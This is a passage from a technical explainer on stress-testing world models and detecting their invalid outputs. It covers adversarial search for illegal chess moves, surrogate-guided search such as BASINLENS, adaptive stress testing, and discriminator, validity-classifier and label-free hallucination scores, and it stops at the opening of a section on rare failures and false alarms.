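The headline contrast is between 17.2 percent, when White followed the model's own preferences, and 97.2 percent under the strongest attack. Games in the two conditions had similar average lengths, so longer play does not explain the difference. But false endings make up more than half of the second figure. For illegal moves alone, the rate rose from 6.0 to 44.5 percent. (The two kinds of failure do not add up to the published totals, and the gap is especially large for random play.)

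The same model chose legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in ordinary test games. Its failure rate per game can be much higher than 0.14 percent, because each game gives it many chances to fail. If errors were independent, the model would make at least one error in about 7 percent of games in which it made 50 moves. The strongest attack raised the failure rate per game far above 7 percent by steering games towards positions where the model was weak.

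The attack still succeeded 95.8 percent of the time when the model chose at random among its four most probable options for each part of a move. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the search finds whole regions where the model has learned the rules poorly, not just isolated errors. Results were similar for a second set of 24 models with a different architecture, LLaMA. The attack took a moderate amount of computation, about 29 seconds per game on one H100 chip, compared with less than a second when White followed the model's predictions.

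More training data made the models harder to attack. Those trained on Lichess games to predict the next part of a move seemed especially robust, partly because of the starting positions. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced the usual openings with 60 random legal moves, the strongest attack succeeded in 86.4 percent of games against one such model, an increase of 48 percentage points. The model had learned to stay close to games that people normally play, and it followed the rules less reliably in other positions.

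False endings are also harder to interpret for this model. About 70 percent of the Lichess games stopped before the rules required it, usually because a player resigned or both agreed to a draw. A model that ends a game early may be imitating its training data correctly, although the study counts this as a violation. The random games contain no early endings, so this explanation does not apply to the model in the table.

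The models that learned equal probabilities for all legal options show another weakness. Training games had at most 150 moves, and many of these models became unreliable as soon as a game passed that length. With 10 million random training games, such a model failed in 90.0 percent of games even when White followed the model's preferences. However, these games lasted 126 moves on average after the opening. The failure rate does not show that this model often played correctly for longer than the model in the table. A developer who will never let a sequence run past 150 steps should therefore apply the same limit to the search.

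### Knowing the board without using it

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to identify, from the final layer, which piece, if any, stood on each of the 64 squares. The attack that targeted a board-state probe tested whether the model chose its moves from the same information. If it did, misleading the probe should also make the model play illegal moves.

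The program caused many errors in the probe's reading, but it was a weak attack, doing worse than random play in the table. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. For this model, only 14.4 percent would have been. If the model had relied on the probe's mistaken board, the share should have been close to 100 percent.

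A comparison of gradients supported the same conclusion. The changes in the final layer that would correct the probe were almost at right angles to those that would improve next-move prediction. Training the model and probe together raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 percent to almost 100 percent, but the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6 percent of games.

This is evidence against using a probe to certify a perception module. The module may contain accurate information about a pedestrian's position, and a probe may read it correctly, while the part that predicts her path uses something else. But these probes covered only the final layer. Information in earlier layers could still affect the choice of move, and Beckmann and colleagues changed a taxi model's turns by altering its internal record of the taxi's location.

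### Learning where to search next

Testers often can't access a module's weights to compute gradients, or list every possible input the way the chess program could list every legal move. They can run a world model from a chosen starting condition, but each run is slow and there are too many conditions to try. A *surrogate* is a fast statistical model that predicts the world model's error for conditions they have not tried.

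A common choice is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar errors, and gives each untested input a predicted error $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. If $y$ contains the errors so far, measured relative to their average, the formulas are

$$\mu(x)=k^\top(K+\tau^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-k^\top(K+\tau^2I)^{-1}k.$$

The matrix $K$ holds the similarity between every pair of tested inputs, the vector $k$ holds the similarity between $x$ and each of them, and $\tau^2$ allows for noise. The term $k(x,x)$ is the similarity of $x$ to itself, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The prediction is a weighted sum of known errors, and its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested inputs.

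The search then works as follows:

1. Test a few random inputs.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to their errors.
3. For every untested input, calculate the *upper confidence bound*, $\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$.
4. Test the input with the highest bound, add its error to the data, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The number $\beta$ controls how much the search favours uncertain inputs. Suppose one input has a predicted error of 1.30 with an uncertainty of 0.10, and another has 1.20 with 0.50. If $\beta$ is 0.35, their bounds are 1.335 and 1.375, so the search tries the second input although its predicted error is lower. If $\beta$ were 0, it would try the first.

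### BASINLENS

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a variant called BASINLENS, which combines the upper confidence bound with small edits to the worst inputs found so far. The main test used PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. Each input specifies the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. Five values for each of these six coordinates give 15,625 combinations. Shi and colleagues removed those that placed the agent too close to the block, or the block too close to the goal, leaving 12,016 valid inputs.

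For each input, they ran the simulation with eight random seeds and compared the world model's final forecast with the simulator's result. The score was the average of the four largest errors, which reduces the influence of one unlucky run but keeps the focus on serious errors. They also subtracted a penalty if little happened in the simulation, to steer the search away from idle scenes.

BASINLENS starts with three random inputs. At each later step, it collects the 16 untested inputs with the highest upper confidence bounds and every valid input that differs in one number from one of the four worst inputs so far. It ranks them mainly by the bound, with small bonuses for closeness to known failures and for distance from everything already tested. Changing one number at a time lets the search explore around a failure through changes with a clear meaning, such as moving the block further left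 in the same scene.

Shi and colleagues repeated each search 64 times and counted how often it found an input with a score of at least 1.60.

| Query budget | Random search | Standard search with a Gaussian process | BASINLENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

Both guided methods clearly beat random search at the largest budget, but the difference between them is less certain. In the 64 paired searches, BASINLENS alone reached the threshold 18 times and the standard search alone nine times. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed, a split at least this favourable to BASINLENS would occur about 6 percent of the time ($p=0.061$). At the smaller budgets, the standard search was slightly ahead.

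BASINLENS did better on some other measures. The highest score it found averaged 1.572, compared with 1.547 for the standard search and 1.512 for random search, and the difference from the standard search was statistically significant ($p=0.0027$). But the standard search was slightly better on a simpler grid, and in four studies of Atari games either random search or an upper-confidence-bound search did best. Someone testing a new world model has good reason to use a surrogate, but less reason to expect the features BASINLENS adds to help.

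Random search had a success rate of 10.9 percent with 64 draws, which implies that about 20 of the 12,016 inputs exceed the threshold. This estimate is imprecise because only seven random searches succeeded, but it suggests that an average over the whole grid would barely reflect these failures.

The second premise of the argument for shared modules requires finding most such inputs, which is also much harder than finding one. In a test on another world model, DINO-WM, Shi and colleagues counted the high-error inputs that a search found within a single connected group. With 32 queries, BASINLENS found 4.9 on average and the standard search found 3.2. The whole set of 512 inputs contained about 26 with that level of error.

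### Checking the failures again

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy scores tends to select scores that are high partly by chance. Shi and colleagues therefore froze the results before running further checks. In a smaller set of 576 inputs, BASINLENS had selected 27, and they retested 24 of these with 16 new random seeds. The failures recurred, with an average error of 1.311. But the error was already high, at 1.186, in the simulator's default starting condition, and it was 1.292 for inputs selected by random search.

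In a second check, Shi and colleagues tested whether failures persisted when the scene changed slightly. They took the eight worst inputs that BASINLENS had found in another grid of 3,510 and moved one number at a time to the next value on the grid. The average error over these inputs and their neighbours was 1.252, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. A repeat with different seeds gave a smaller difference, 0.997 against roughly 0.65 for both comparisons. The errors therefore extended beyond single inputs to the regions around them.

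The PushT scores depend on a probe that converts the world model's internal state into positions, so an error in the probe could be mistaken for an error in the forecast. Shi and colleagues checked for this in a navigation task called TwoRooms. Changing only the starting position raised the position prediction error from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's own error on real states rose only from 1.13 to 1.66. The probe alone is therefore unlikely to explain that failure. In a third task, which required passing through an opening in a wall, DINO-WM predicted that the agent would stay on its original side in 92 of 900 valid scenes where it actually went through.

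The scenes with the largest prediction errors are not always the ones that matter most to a planner. Shi and colleagues compared a planner that ranked possible actions with the world model against one that ranked them with the simulator. At high-error starting conditions, using the world model reduced progress from 0.344 to −0.100. Progress fell by a similar amount at middling conditions, from 0.532 to 0.061, and at random ones it fell from 0.373 to 0.045. Each group had only four starting conditions, but the results give no sign that the search had found scenes that were unusually bad for planning.

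### Looking for likely failures

The methods described so far rank failures only by severity. *Adaptive stress testing* instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that leads to a failure. Koren and colleagues applied it to automated driving in 2018. Shi and colleagues describe it as a search for failures in decisions, whereas their own method searches for failures in predictions.

The testers first define a failure, such as a collision, and supply a probability for every disturbance they allow. A disturbance might be a pedestrian's sudden acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. If $\delta_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, the goal is

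$$\max_{\delta_1,\ldots,\delta_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\delta_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a failure.}$$

The search treats the choice of disturbances as a game:

1. An algorithm chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances one step.
2. The algorithm receives a higher reward for a more probable disturbance.
3. If the run ends without a failure, it receives a large penalty, which can be smaller for a near miss.
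4. The algorithm repeats the runs and learns to choose disturbances with a higher total reward, using reinforcement learning or a tree search.

Suppose a pedestrian can cause a collision either by sprinting into the road, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or by hesitating three times, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The second sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search ranks it higher. To test a world model, engineers could count a forecast error above some threshold as the failure, instead of a collision.

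This ranking depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that the testers supply. If their model of pedestrians assigns hesitation a low probability, the search will favour the sprint, even if real pedestrians often hesitate.

### Failures that may never occur in use

One objection to adversarial testing is that the failures it finds may never happen in practice. Ordinary chess players don't choose moves to make an illegal reply more likely, and robot operators don't pick the worst of 12,016 starting positions. Engineers who work on these cases have less time for common ones.

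Shi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They stress that a valid input need not be common, and they do not use their results to estimate how often failures occur. A search deliberately visits bad inputs more often than users would, so the share of failures among its queries has no direct connection to the share in use. To calculate that share, developers need the probability $q(x)$ of each input in use:

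$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_{x:\,R(x)\ge\theta}q(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the error that counts as a failure. In the PushT grid, if about 20 inputs fail and every input is equally common, the failure rate is roughly 0.2 percent. If a factory always places its block in one of those 20 arrangements, the rate is 100 percent, and if it never does, the rate is zero. The search results are the same in all three cases, because only the failure rate depends on how often each input occurs in a workload.

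Testers can check other properties without knowing $q$. They can use the simulator or rule book to confirm that an input is valid, rerun it with new random seeds to see whether the failure recurs, and test whether neighbouring inputs also fail. These checks rule out impossible scenes and failures that appeared by chance. They also help testers set priorities, since a real scene is more likely to fall in a wide region of failures than on a single point, provided that real scenes occur in that part of the input space.

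Casper gives another reason to test beyond normal conditions. Engineers may design a building to carry five times its expected maximum load, and he suggests that AI developers should likewise test models under greater stresses than they expect in use. The comparison is limited because weight lies on a single scale, so a floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one. Inputs to a perception module cannot be ranked this way, and a module that handles a severe change in lighting may still fail when a pedestrian carries an umbrella.

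The objection is also weaker when an attacker can make a rare input common. A planner may do the same if it selects actions whose results the world model overestimates. When neither applies, developers can compare each failure with recordings from actual use. If BASINLENS finds that forecasts fail when the agent starts in one corner, developers can count how often the agent has started there and decide whether to repair the model or keep the agent out.

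## How a discriminator flags invalid outputs

Any search will miss some failures. To catch them during use, developers can add a discriminator that scores each new output and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. People use "discriminator" loosely for at least three devices, which learn from different data.

| Device | What it learns from | What its number means | When it raises a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
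| Real-versus-generated discriminator | Real recordings and the outputs of a generator | How likely the output is to be a real recording, in an equal mix of the two | The number is low |
| Validity classifier | Outputs that a test oracle has marked valid or invalid | How likely the oracle is to call the output invalid, or what rating people would give it | The probability is high, or the rating is low |
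| Label-free score | No outputs marked valid or invalid | How unstable, inconsistent or unusual the output is | The score is far above its normal level |

Only the validity classifier learns to distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones, which is what developers care about, and it can be no better than its oracle. The other two methods measure something that often accompanies invalidity.

To choose a threshold, developers run the device on outputs whose validity they already know. They count the share of invalid outputs that it flags and the share of valid ones, which is the *false alarm rate*. A more sensitive threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise all possible thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random invalid output gets a more alarming number than a random valid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.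 (The share of flags that turn out to be right also depends on how rare failures are.)

### Networks trained on real and generated outputs

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into images or other data, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these outputs from real examples. The two train in alternation, and the generator adjusts its outputs until the discriminator gives them high scores. The trained discriminator seems like a ready-made detector of bad outputs.

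Its number $D(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, and training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))].$$

Here $p$ is the density of real data and $q$ is the density of generated data. A density measures how often examples fall near a given point. Each point $x$ therefore contributes $p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the total. An ideal discriminator can choose its value at each point separately, so we can find the best value by setting the slope of this contribution to zero:

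$$\frac{p(x)}{D(x)}-\frac{q(x)}{1-D(x)}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The table applies the formula to a driving world model, with invented densities.

| Prediction | $p$ | $q$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car stops at a stop sign, as often as in reality | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A lorry's wheel rolls across the motorway, ten times as often as in reality | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
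| A car sits inside a crash barrier | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A driver runs the stop sign, which the model never predicts | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| A car floats above the road, which the model never predicts | 0 | 0 | undefined |

With any threshold between 0.09 and 0.5, the discriminator correctly flags the car in the barrier. It would also catch the impossible midpoint that average squared error rewards on the divided road. But it also flags the rolling wheel, which is rare but valid. The wheel gets a low value because the model predicts such accidents too often. This is a real fault in the model's probabilities, but not in any single prediction.

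The formula gives 0/0 for the floating car. No such car appeared in the recordings or the model's outputs, so training did not constrain the discriminator's response to it. If a retrained world model begins to predict floating cars, the old discriminator may give them any value.

When the generator matches reality exactly, $p=q$ everywhere and the ideal discriminator always returns 1/2. This is harmless while that generator stays in use, because the generator no longer makes invalid outputs. But developers cannot reuse this discriminator to check a different model.

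(For a world model, both densities should also depend on the recent past and the action. A discriminator that sees only the predicted scene will accept an ordinary picture of a stationary car, even if the car was doing 100 kilometres an hour a tenth of a second earlier.)

### Can a GAN detect anomalies?

Anomaly detection means finding unusual examples after training only on normal ones. Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard (2018), in *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN*, explain why a GAN's discriminator may not work well for this. They quote a warning from the inventor of GANs that "the discriminator is not a generalized detector of weird things". The discriminator learns to separate real data from one generator's outputs, so it should help only if the generator can produce something like the anomalies that developers expect.

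Their experiments used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant whose discriminator, the *critic*, outputs any real number instead of a probability. They first trained it on 100,000 points that formed seven clusters on a plane, and treated a point as anomalous if the critic's value fell outside the range it gave the training points. The results looked promising, so they trained a GAN on handwritten digits from 1 to 9 and gave the critic zeros as anomalies, but its values did not separate the zeros from the other digits. Haloui and colleagues suspect that the number of dimensions caused this, since a digit image has 784 pixels and a point on the plane has two coordinates.

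Using the generator worked better. Another network learned to find the random numbers from which the generator would best reproduce an image, and the image was flagged as an anomaly if it differed too much from its reproduction. Label-free scores for world models use a similar comparison.

Another remedy is to stop the generator from becoming too good. In *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2018) explain that the generator's first outputs are almost random, so the discriminator draws its boundary far from the real data. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, but as the generated examples become indistinguishable from real ones, the discriminator's output degenerates towards 1/2. They therefore penalize the generator more when its examples fall where the real data lie, so that it keeps producing near misses.

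The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and treated one class at a time as normal and the rest as anomalies. The penalty alone raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.647 for an ordinary GAN to 0.657. Averaging the rescaled values of several discriminators raised it further, to 0.687.

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, defend the discriminator. They point out that the argument about 1/2 assumes a generator that matches the whole distribution of real data. In practice, a GAN has a finite set of real examples $x_i$, and the generator's products spread out around them. For a Wasserstein GAN, Han and colleagues prove that the ideal critic then satisfies

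$$D^*(x)=\max_i\left[D^*(x_i)-\lVert x-x_i\rVert\right]$$

at every point $x$ that the generator can produce. Its value falls with distance from the real examples, so it still carries information at the end of training. If one recording has a value of 5 and no other recording is relevant, a product at distance 2 has a value of 3. Several generators together should produce a wider range of bad examples than one, and so give the discriminators better training.

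Han and colleagues therefore trained three generators and three discriminators together, pairing them at random. In most of their detectors, an encoder and decoder compress and rebuild each image, and the detector adds up two differences between the original and the copy, one in the pixels and one in the discriminator's internal activity. An unusual feature tends to disappear in the copy, which increases both differences. None of the detectors uses the discriminator's number directly.

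On CIFAR-10, with one class as the anomaly and the other nine as normal, the average AUROC of the best single design rose from 0.731 to 0.868, but with frogs as the anomaly, its AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.764. Han and colleagues took several of the single-model figures from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the average gain. Giving more weight to the discriminator's part of the sum improved detection, which is good evidence that the discriminator's internal activity is useful even if its final output is not.

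This defence does not answer the main objection. By the same theorem, the critic's values do not affect the training objective at points that are neither real examples nor something a generator could produce. Adding generators shrinks that region but does not remove it. These benchmarks also measure unfamiliarity rather than invalidity, since a frog is a valid thing to photograph. A critic whose value falls with distance from past recordings will also give low values to rare but valid events.

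### Classifiers trained on marked outputs

A validity classifier avoids this confusion if its training set includes rare valid outputs and people or a simulator have marked them correctly. Its number can also lead directly to a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives a probability $P$ that an output is invalid, a missed failure costs $C_m$, and a false alarm costs $C_f$. Raising a flag has the lower expected cost when

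$$P\,C_m>(1-P)\,C_f,\quad\text{or}\quad P>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If a missed failure is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every output whose probability of being invalid, $P$, is above 1 percent. This rule requires accurate probabilities. A GAN discriminator's $D(x)$ cannot be used as $1-P$, because the density of the generator's samples is not the density of invalid outputs.

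A program can check millions of a chess model's moves, but a person usually has to judge generated video, so labels are expensive. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video world models, uses a plausibility scorer trained on about 6,000 generated videos. Three trained annotators rated each video from 1 to 5, and the developers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that processes images and text, to predict these ratings.

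The scorer receives two frames per second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves about seven metres between frames, so it could pass through a barrier without any frame showing the contact. The scorer's ratings also combine visual realism with physical plausibility, so a blurred but physically correct prediction may lose points.

*PhysicsLENS* (2026) tested how well such judges agree with people by comparing automated scores with human judgments of 439 generated videos. When asked directly whether a video was physically plausible, many vision-language models (the same type as Qwen3-VL) did little better than chance. Asking about specific errors, such as objects vanishing, floating or passing through one another, improved the AUROC for eight of the ten models. Combining all ten models' answers with signals measured from the video reached 0.71 on one measure of plausibility.

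However, a much cruder method reached 0.72 on the same measure by giving every video from the same generator the same score. Some generators make better videos than others, so a judge can agree with people fairly well without finding the faults in any particular video. Among videos from the same generator, the crude method necessarily scores 0.5, and the combined judge scored 0.67. The judge's 0.67 is more relevant than its overall score to a developer who wants to flag individual outputs of a single world model.

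Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PhyRubric*, tried to improve the labels. They argue that a single rating leaves annotators to weigh different errors by personal standards, and that a classifier inherits this noise. Their method starts from the text prompt, before anyone has seen a video. If the prompt describes switching on a desk lamp, for example, a rubric lists what a correct video must show and which visible signs count as violations. Each violation has a severity that caps the score: 1 for a fatal error such as an object vanishing, 2 if the central event goes wrong, 3 for another major error, and 4 for a minor flaw. If $F$ is the set of violations found, $c_i$ is the cap for violation $i$, and $h$ is the number of violations that are at least major, the score is

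$$\max\left(1,\ \min_{i\in F}c_i-\max(0,h-1)\right),$$

or 5 if there are none. A lamp that lights while the desk beneath it stays dark is one major error, which gives a score of 3. A second major error lowers it to 2.

An AI annotator built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied the rubrics to 3,788 videos, zooming in on brief events at the full frame rate. Chen and colleagues then trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on the resulting labels. Given only the prompt and the video, the model outputs a score and a description of the violation. The researchers report that it agrees with human judgments more closely than earlier open judges do, and about as closely as Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon does.

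The comparison may make the new judge look better than it is. For the benchmark videos, people checked verdicts drafted by the same AI annotator that the judge learned from, instead of starting from scratch. If they left some of the annotator's mistakes uncorrected, the judge would get credit for repeating them.

The benchmark also shows that generators often avoid physical errors by not showing the requested event, so a judge that looks only for violations can score them too highly. On prompts about light and optics, the small generator Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B scored 4.36 out of 5 for physical plausibility, higher than the 3.96 of Seedance 2.5, the strongest generator overall. But only 12.5 percent of its videos were both plausible and faithful to the prompt, compared with 49 percent for Seedance. A world model could likewise pass a plausibility check by predicting an empty road, so a validity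 classifier for predictions needs information about what the scene contained and what action the car took.

### Scores that need no labels

A label-free score measures the module's own behaviour, so nobody has to mark its outputs. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports the largest test of this approach on world models so far. Hansen and Wang define a hallucination as an output that looks fluent and plausible but departs from what the environment would really do. They assembled 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated control tasks, from robot manipulation to arcade games. They used 200 tasks for pretraining and held out the other 10 as unseen environments.

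Their world model has 350 million parameters and works in stages. A *tokenizer* encodes each frame as an array of numbers, the latent code. A dynamics model then predicts the next code from past codes and the action, and the tokenizer's decoder turns the code back into an image. Each stage can fail in its own way:

- The tokenizer can misrepresent the scene before any prediction takes place. For example, it may encode an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data.
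- The dynamics model can ignore the action and produce a plausible future that would look the same whatever the agent did.
- A longer prediction can diverge into an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

Hansen and Wang devised one score with each failure in mind. The *round-trip residual* takes a predicted code $\hat z$, decodes it into an image, and encodes the image again:

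$$u_r=\lVert\hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\rVert.$$

If the code stands for a corrupted scene that the tokenizer represents badly, the second code will differ from the first. The dynamics model starts from random noise and refines it into a prediction over several small steps, and *flow instability* measures how much its estimate of the final result still changes during the second half of these steps. *Inter-seed variance* measures how much the results differ when a prediction is repeated with different random noise.

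All three scores rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divided each by $m$, the typical change in the latent code from one step to the next.

### How accurate the scores were

On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each score tended to be higher when the prediction was worse, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude. Hansen and Wang also tested whether the scores could identify two kinds of failure. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the model's error by less than 10 percent, and a scene as divergent if the prediction was no closer to the real video than the last observed frame repeated throughout.

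| Score | AUROC for ignored actions | AUROC for divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not divided by motion | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Motion $m$ alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

These figures are high for scores that use no labels, but motion alone identified divergent scenes nearly as well, and slightly better than the round-trip residual did. The definition of divergence may explain this. When little moves, a repeated frame is almost perfect and very hard to beat, and dividing by a small $m$ also raises the scores. The result for ignored actions is more convincing because all three scores clearly beat motion there.

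The figures also seem to describe whole tasks. Hansen and Wang aggregated the results by task, and the number of training frames is the same for every sequence in a task, so that number could not rank sequences within a task. A runtime flag has to pick out the bad moments in a task the model usually handles well, and a score that correctly picks out the tasks a model handles badly may be worse at this.

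Inter-seed variance can also mislead when several futures are possible. On the divided road, a correct model predicts +1 half the time and −1 half the time, which gives a variance of 1, while a model that always puts the car inside the barrier has a variance of 0. A threshold on this score would flag the correct model and pass the faulty one. The round-trip residual can also miss errors, because a predicted code that represents a familiar but wrong maze may change little when decoded and re-encoded.

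### From a warning to better training data

Hansen and Wang believe that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem, occurring where the training data contain few examples of a state and action. The original data were very uneven, with the 20 largest tasks supplying 26 percent of all frames. Coverage-aware training gave the tokenizer and the dynamics model 30,000 more steps each, with every task equally likely to be sampled.

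On held-out recordings from the 200 familiar tasks, predictions improved by 0.88 decibels relative to the repeated frame, or about 18 percent less squared error. The ratio of the error with shuffled actions to the normal error rose by 0.29, so the model relied more on actions. All three warning scores fell. When only the tokenizer received the balanced data and the dynamics model continued with ordinary sampling, the ratio rose by just 0.02, so most of the gain came from balanced sampling rather than longer training.

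Rebalancing did not improve predictions on the 10 unseen tasks, which were 12.44 decibels worse than a repeated frame before coverage-aware training and 12.52 worse after it. The main obstacle was Hansen and Wang's tokenizer, which could not represent the new scenes. Wan 2.1 VAE, a tokenizer other developers had trained on far larger datasets, reproduced them at least as accurately as scenes from the familiar tasks. This supports the idea that broad experience makes a shared perception module more reliable. But after further training on the new tasks, Hansen and Wang's tokenizer outperformed Wan 2.1 VAE.

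Collecting new data helped, although rebalancing had not. To choose what to record, Hansen and Wang had the model predict the results of many possible action sequences, and the system carried out the sequence with the highest predicted round-trip residual. After retraining with 50 such recordings per task, the model's predictions became 3.00 decibels better than a repeated frame.

They then used the model for planning and measured performance on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.276 before retraining, 0.228 after retraining on data from random actions, 0.325 on data selected using the residual, and 0.362 on recordings of expert policies or human play. Each figure rests on only three episodes per task, so the small differences are uncertain. All the environments were simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results extend to larger models and real robots with noisy sensors.

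### Finding and repairing the faulty part

A flag on a whole prediction doesn't show which part is wrong. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) addresses this with an extra network that can detect a bad prediction, locate the error and suggest a correction. The network learns only from real transitions, so it doesn't need validity labels or examples of the world model's mistakes.

For training, Alrasheed and colleagues take a real pair of successive states, add random noise to the later one, and train the network to point back towards the original. Faced with a prediction $\hat z$, the trained network $s_\theta$ produces a direction in which the prediction would have to move to become a more likely successor of the current state $z_t$. They use this direction in a loop:

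1. **Detect.** Calculate the squared length of the direction, $\lVert s_\theta(\hat z\mid z_t)\rVert^2$. Subtract the average for predictions known to be correct and divide by their standard deviation. A high result raises a flag.
2. **Localise.** Split the direction into the parts that belong to each of the 196 patches of the image. The longest parts mark the suspect patches.
3. **Correct.** Move the prediction a short way along the direction, with a pull back towards its original value. Repeat until the score is low enough or a limit on the number of steps is reached, and keep the version with the lowest score.

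The test used a frozen copy of DINO-WM in two simulated navigation tasks. Alrasheed and colleagues called a prediction incorrect if its error was above the median, so half of the predictions were incorrect by definition. For comparison, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to valid states and flagged predictions far from its centre.

| Task | Detection AUROC | AUROC of the simple comparison | Localisation (0.50 is chance) | Change in error after one correction |
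|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 | −6.4% |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 | −3.0% |

The localisation column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the patches that the network marks do contain errors. In PointMaze, where the agent occupies only a small region of the image, the network located errors well but was much less reliable at detection, which means deciding whether the prediction as a whole was bad.

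An AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance but far from the performance assumed in the argument for shared modules. If the scores of correct and incorrect predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the incorrect predictions would also flag about 53 percent of the correct ones, and a car that slowed down at every flag would hardly be usable.

The corrections were small, but they improved at least 98.5 percent of predictions in each task. In longer predictions, the benefit of a single early correction soon disappeared, so the system had to correct every step. Doing so in the Wall task reduced the error by 8.2 percent at the first step and 3.5 percent at the ninth. The study did not test whether the corrections helped a planner make better decisions.

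Alrasheed and colleagues explain that the gains are limited because the network can only move a prediction back into the set of possible next states. It cannot correct a prediction that is possible but wrong. The stop sign case has the same problem, since both stopping and driving through are possible.

The main version of the network does not receive the action, so it can accept a prediction in which the agent turns left after a command to turn right. Alrasheed and colleagues tried a second detector that infers the action from the predicted change and compares it with the real command. Its AUROC was 0.490, no better than chance. They suggest that the world model carries the command into its predictions even when those predictions are wrong, so the inferred action still matches it. They expect the check to be more useful in environments where the same action can have several results.

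### Flags on inputs

The devices above check what a module produces. A system can also check what goes into it, because a good perception module will still fail if mud covers the camera. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use the world model itself for this check. Their paper, in the 2026 Findings volume of the computer-vision conference CVPR, measures how far new sensor data move the model's internal state from what it expected:

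$$\text{surprise}=\mathrm{KL}\left[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\ \Vert\ p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\right].$$

The distribution $p$ is the model's expectation for the internal state $z_t$, given its record of the past $h_t$. The distribution $q$ also depends on the new data $x_t$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two are equal and grows as they become more different. When Zollicoffer and colleagues added noise to the sensors, surprise rose with the strength of the noise.

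If a machine has several sensors, the method looks for the combination with the least surprise and ignores the rest. The agent first trains with sensors randomly missing so that it can cope when one disappears. In the CARLA driving simulator, the method preserved more of the agent's performance than the alternatives did as up to five sensors failed, with at least one sensor always unaffected.

With a single sensor there is nothing to switch to, and the method uses reconstruction error in place of surprise:

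1. Let the model reconstruct the new frame. Accept the frame if the error is below a threshold, which Zollicoffer and colleagues set five standard deviations from the average under normal conditions.
2. If the error is too high, remove noise from the frame and check it again.
3. If the cleaned frame also fails, discard it and continue with the world model's own prediction of the scene.

Filtering was tested on two very different world models. With DreamerV3 on a four-lane road in CARLA, it achieved the highest scores under every type of noise tested. With Cosmos-Predict 2.5, which generates video, it raised a combined measure of video quality from 0.755 to 0.810 when 75 percent of the input frames were corrupted. That measure covers consistency, smoothness and image quality, but does not show whether the predicted events were right.

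When the discriminator flags an output, the system discounts the prediction and relies on the sensors, and when it flags an input, the system does the opposite. Surprise alone can't determine which to flag, because it measures only the disagreement between the prediction and the sensor data, and either may be wrong.

Suppose a child runs into the road from behind a parked van. The camera data are correct, but the model predicted an empty road, so surprise is high. If the radar has not yet detected the child, the combination of sensors with the least surprise may leave out the camera. The car would then keep driving based on a forecast that the road is clear. Zollicoffer and colleagues propose that a machine that has rejected its sensor data should switch to a cautious policy such as pulling over, which would reduce the danger if the car begins to brake in time.

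## Why discriminators miss failures

The argument for shared modules depends on the assumption that a discriminator catches 90 percent of the failures that remain after adversarial testing. A discriminator can catch fewer for several reasons, and even one that catches more may be hard to use because the failures are so rare.

### Rare failures and false alarms

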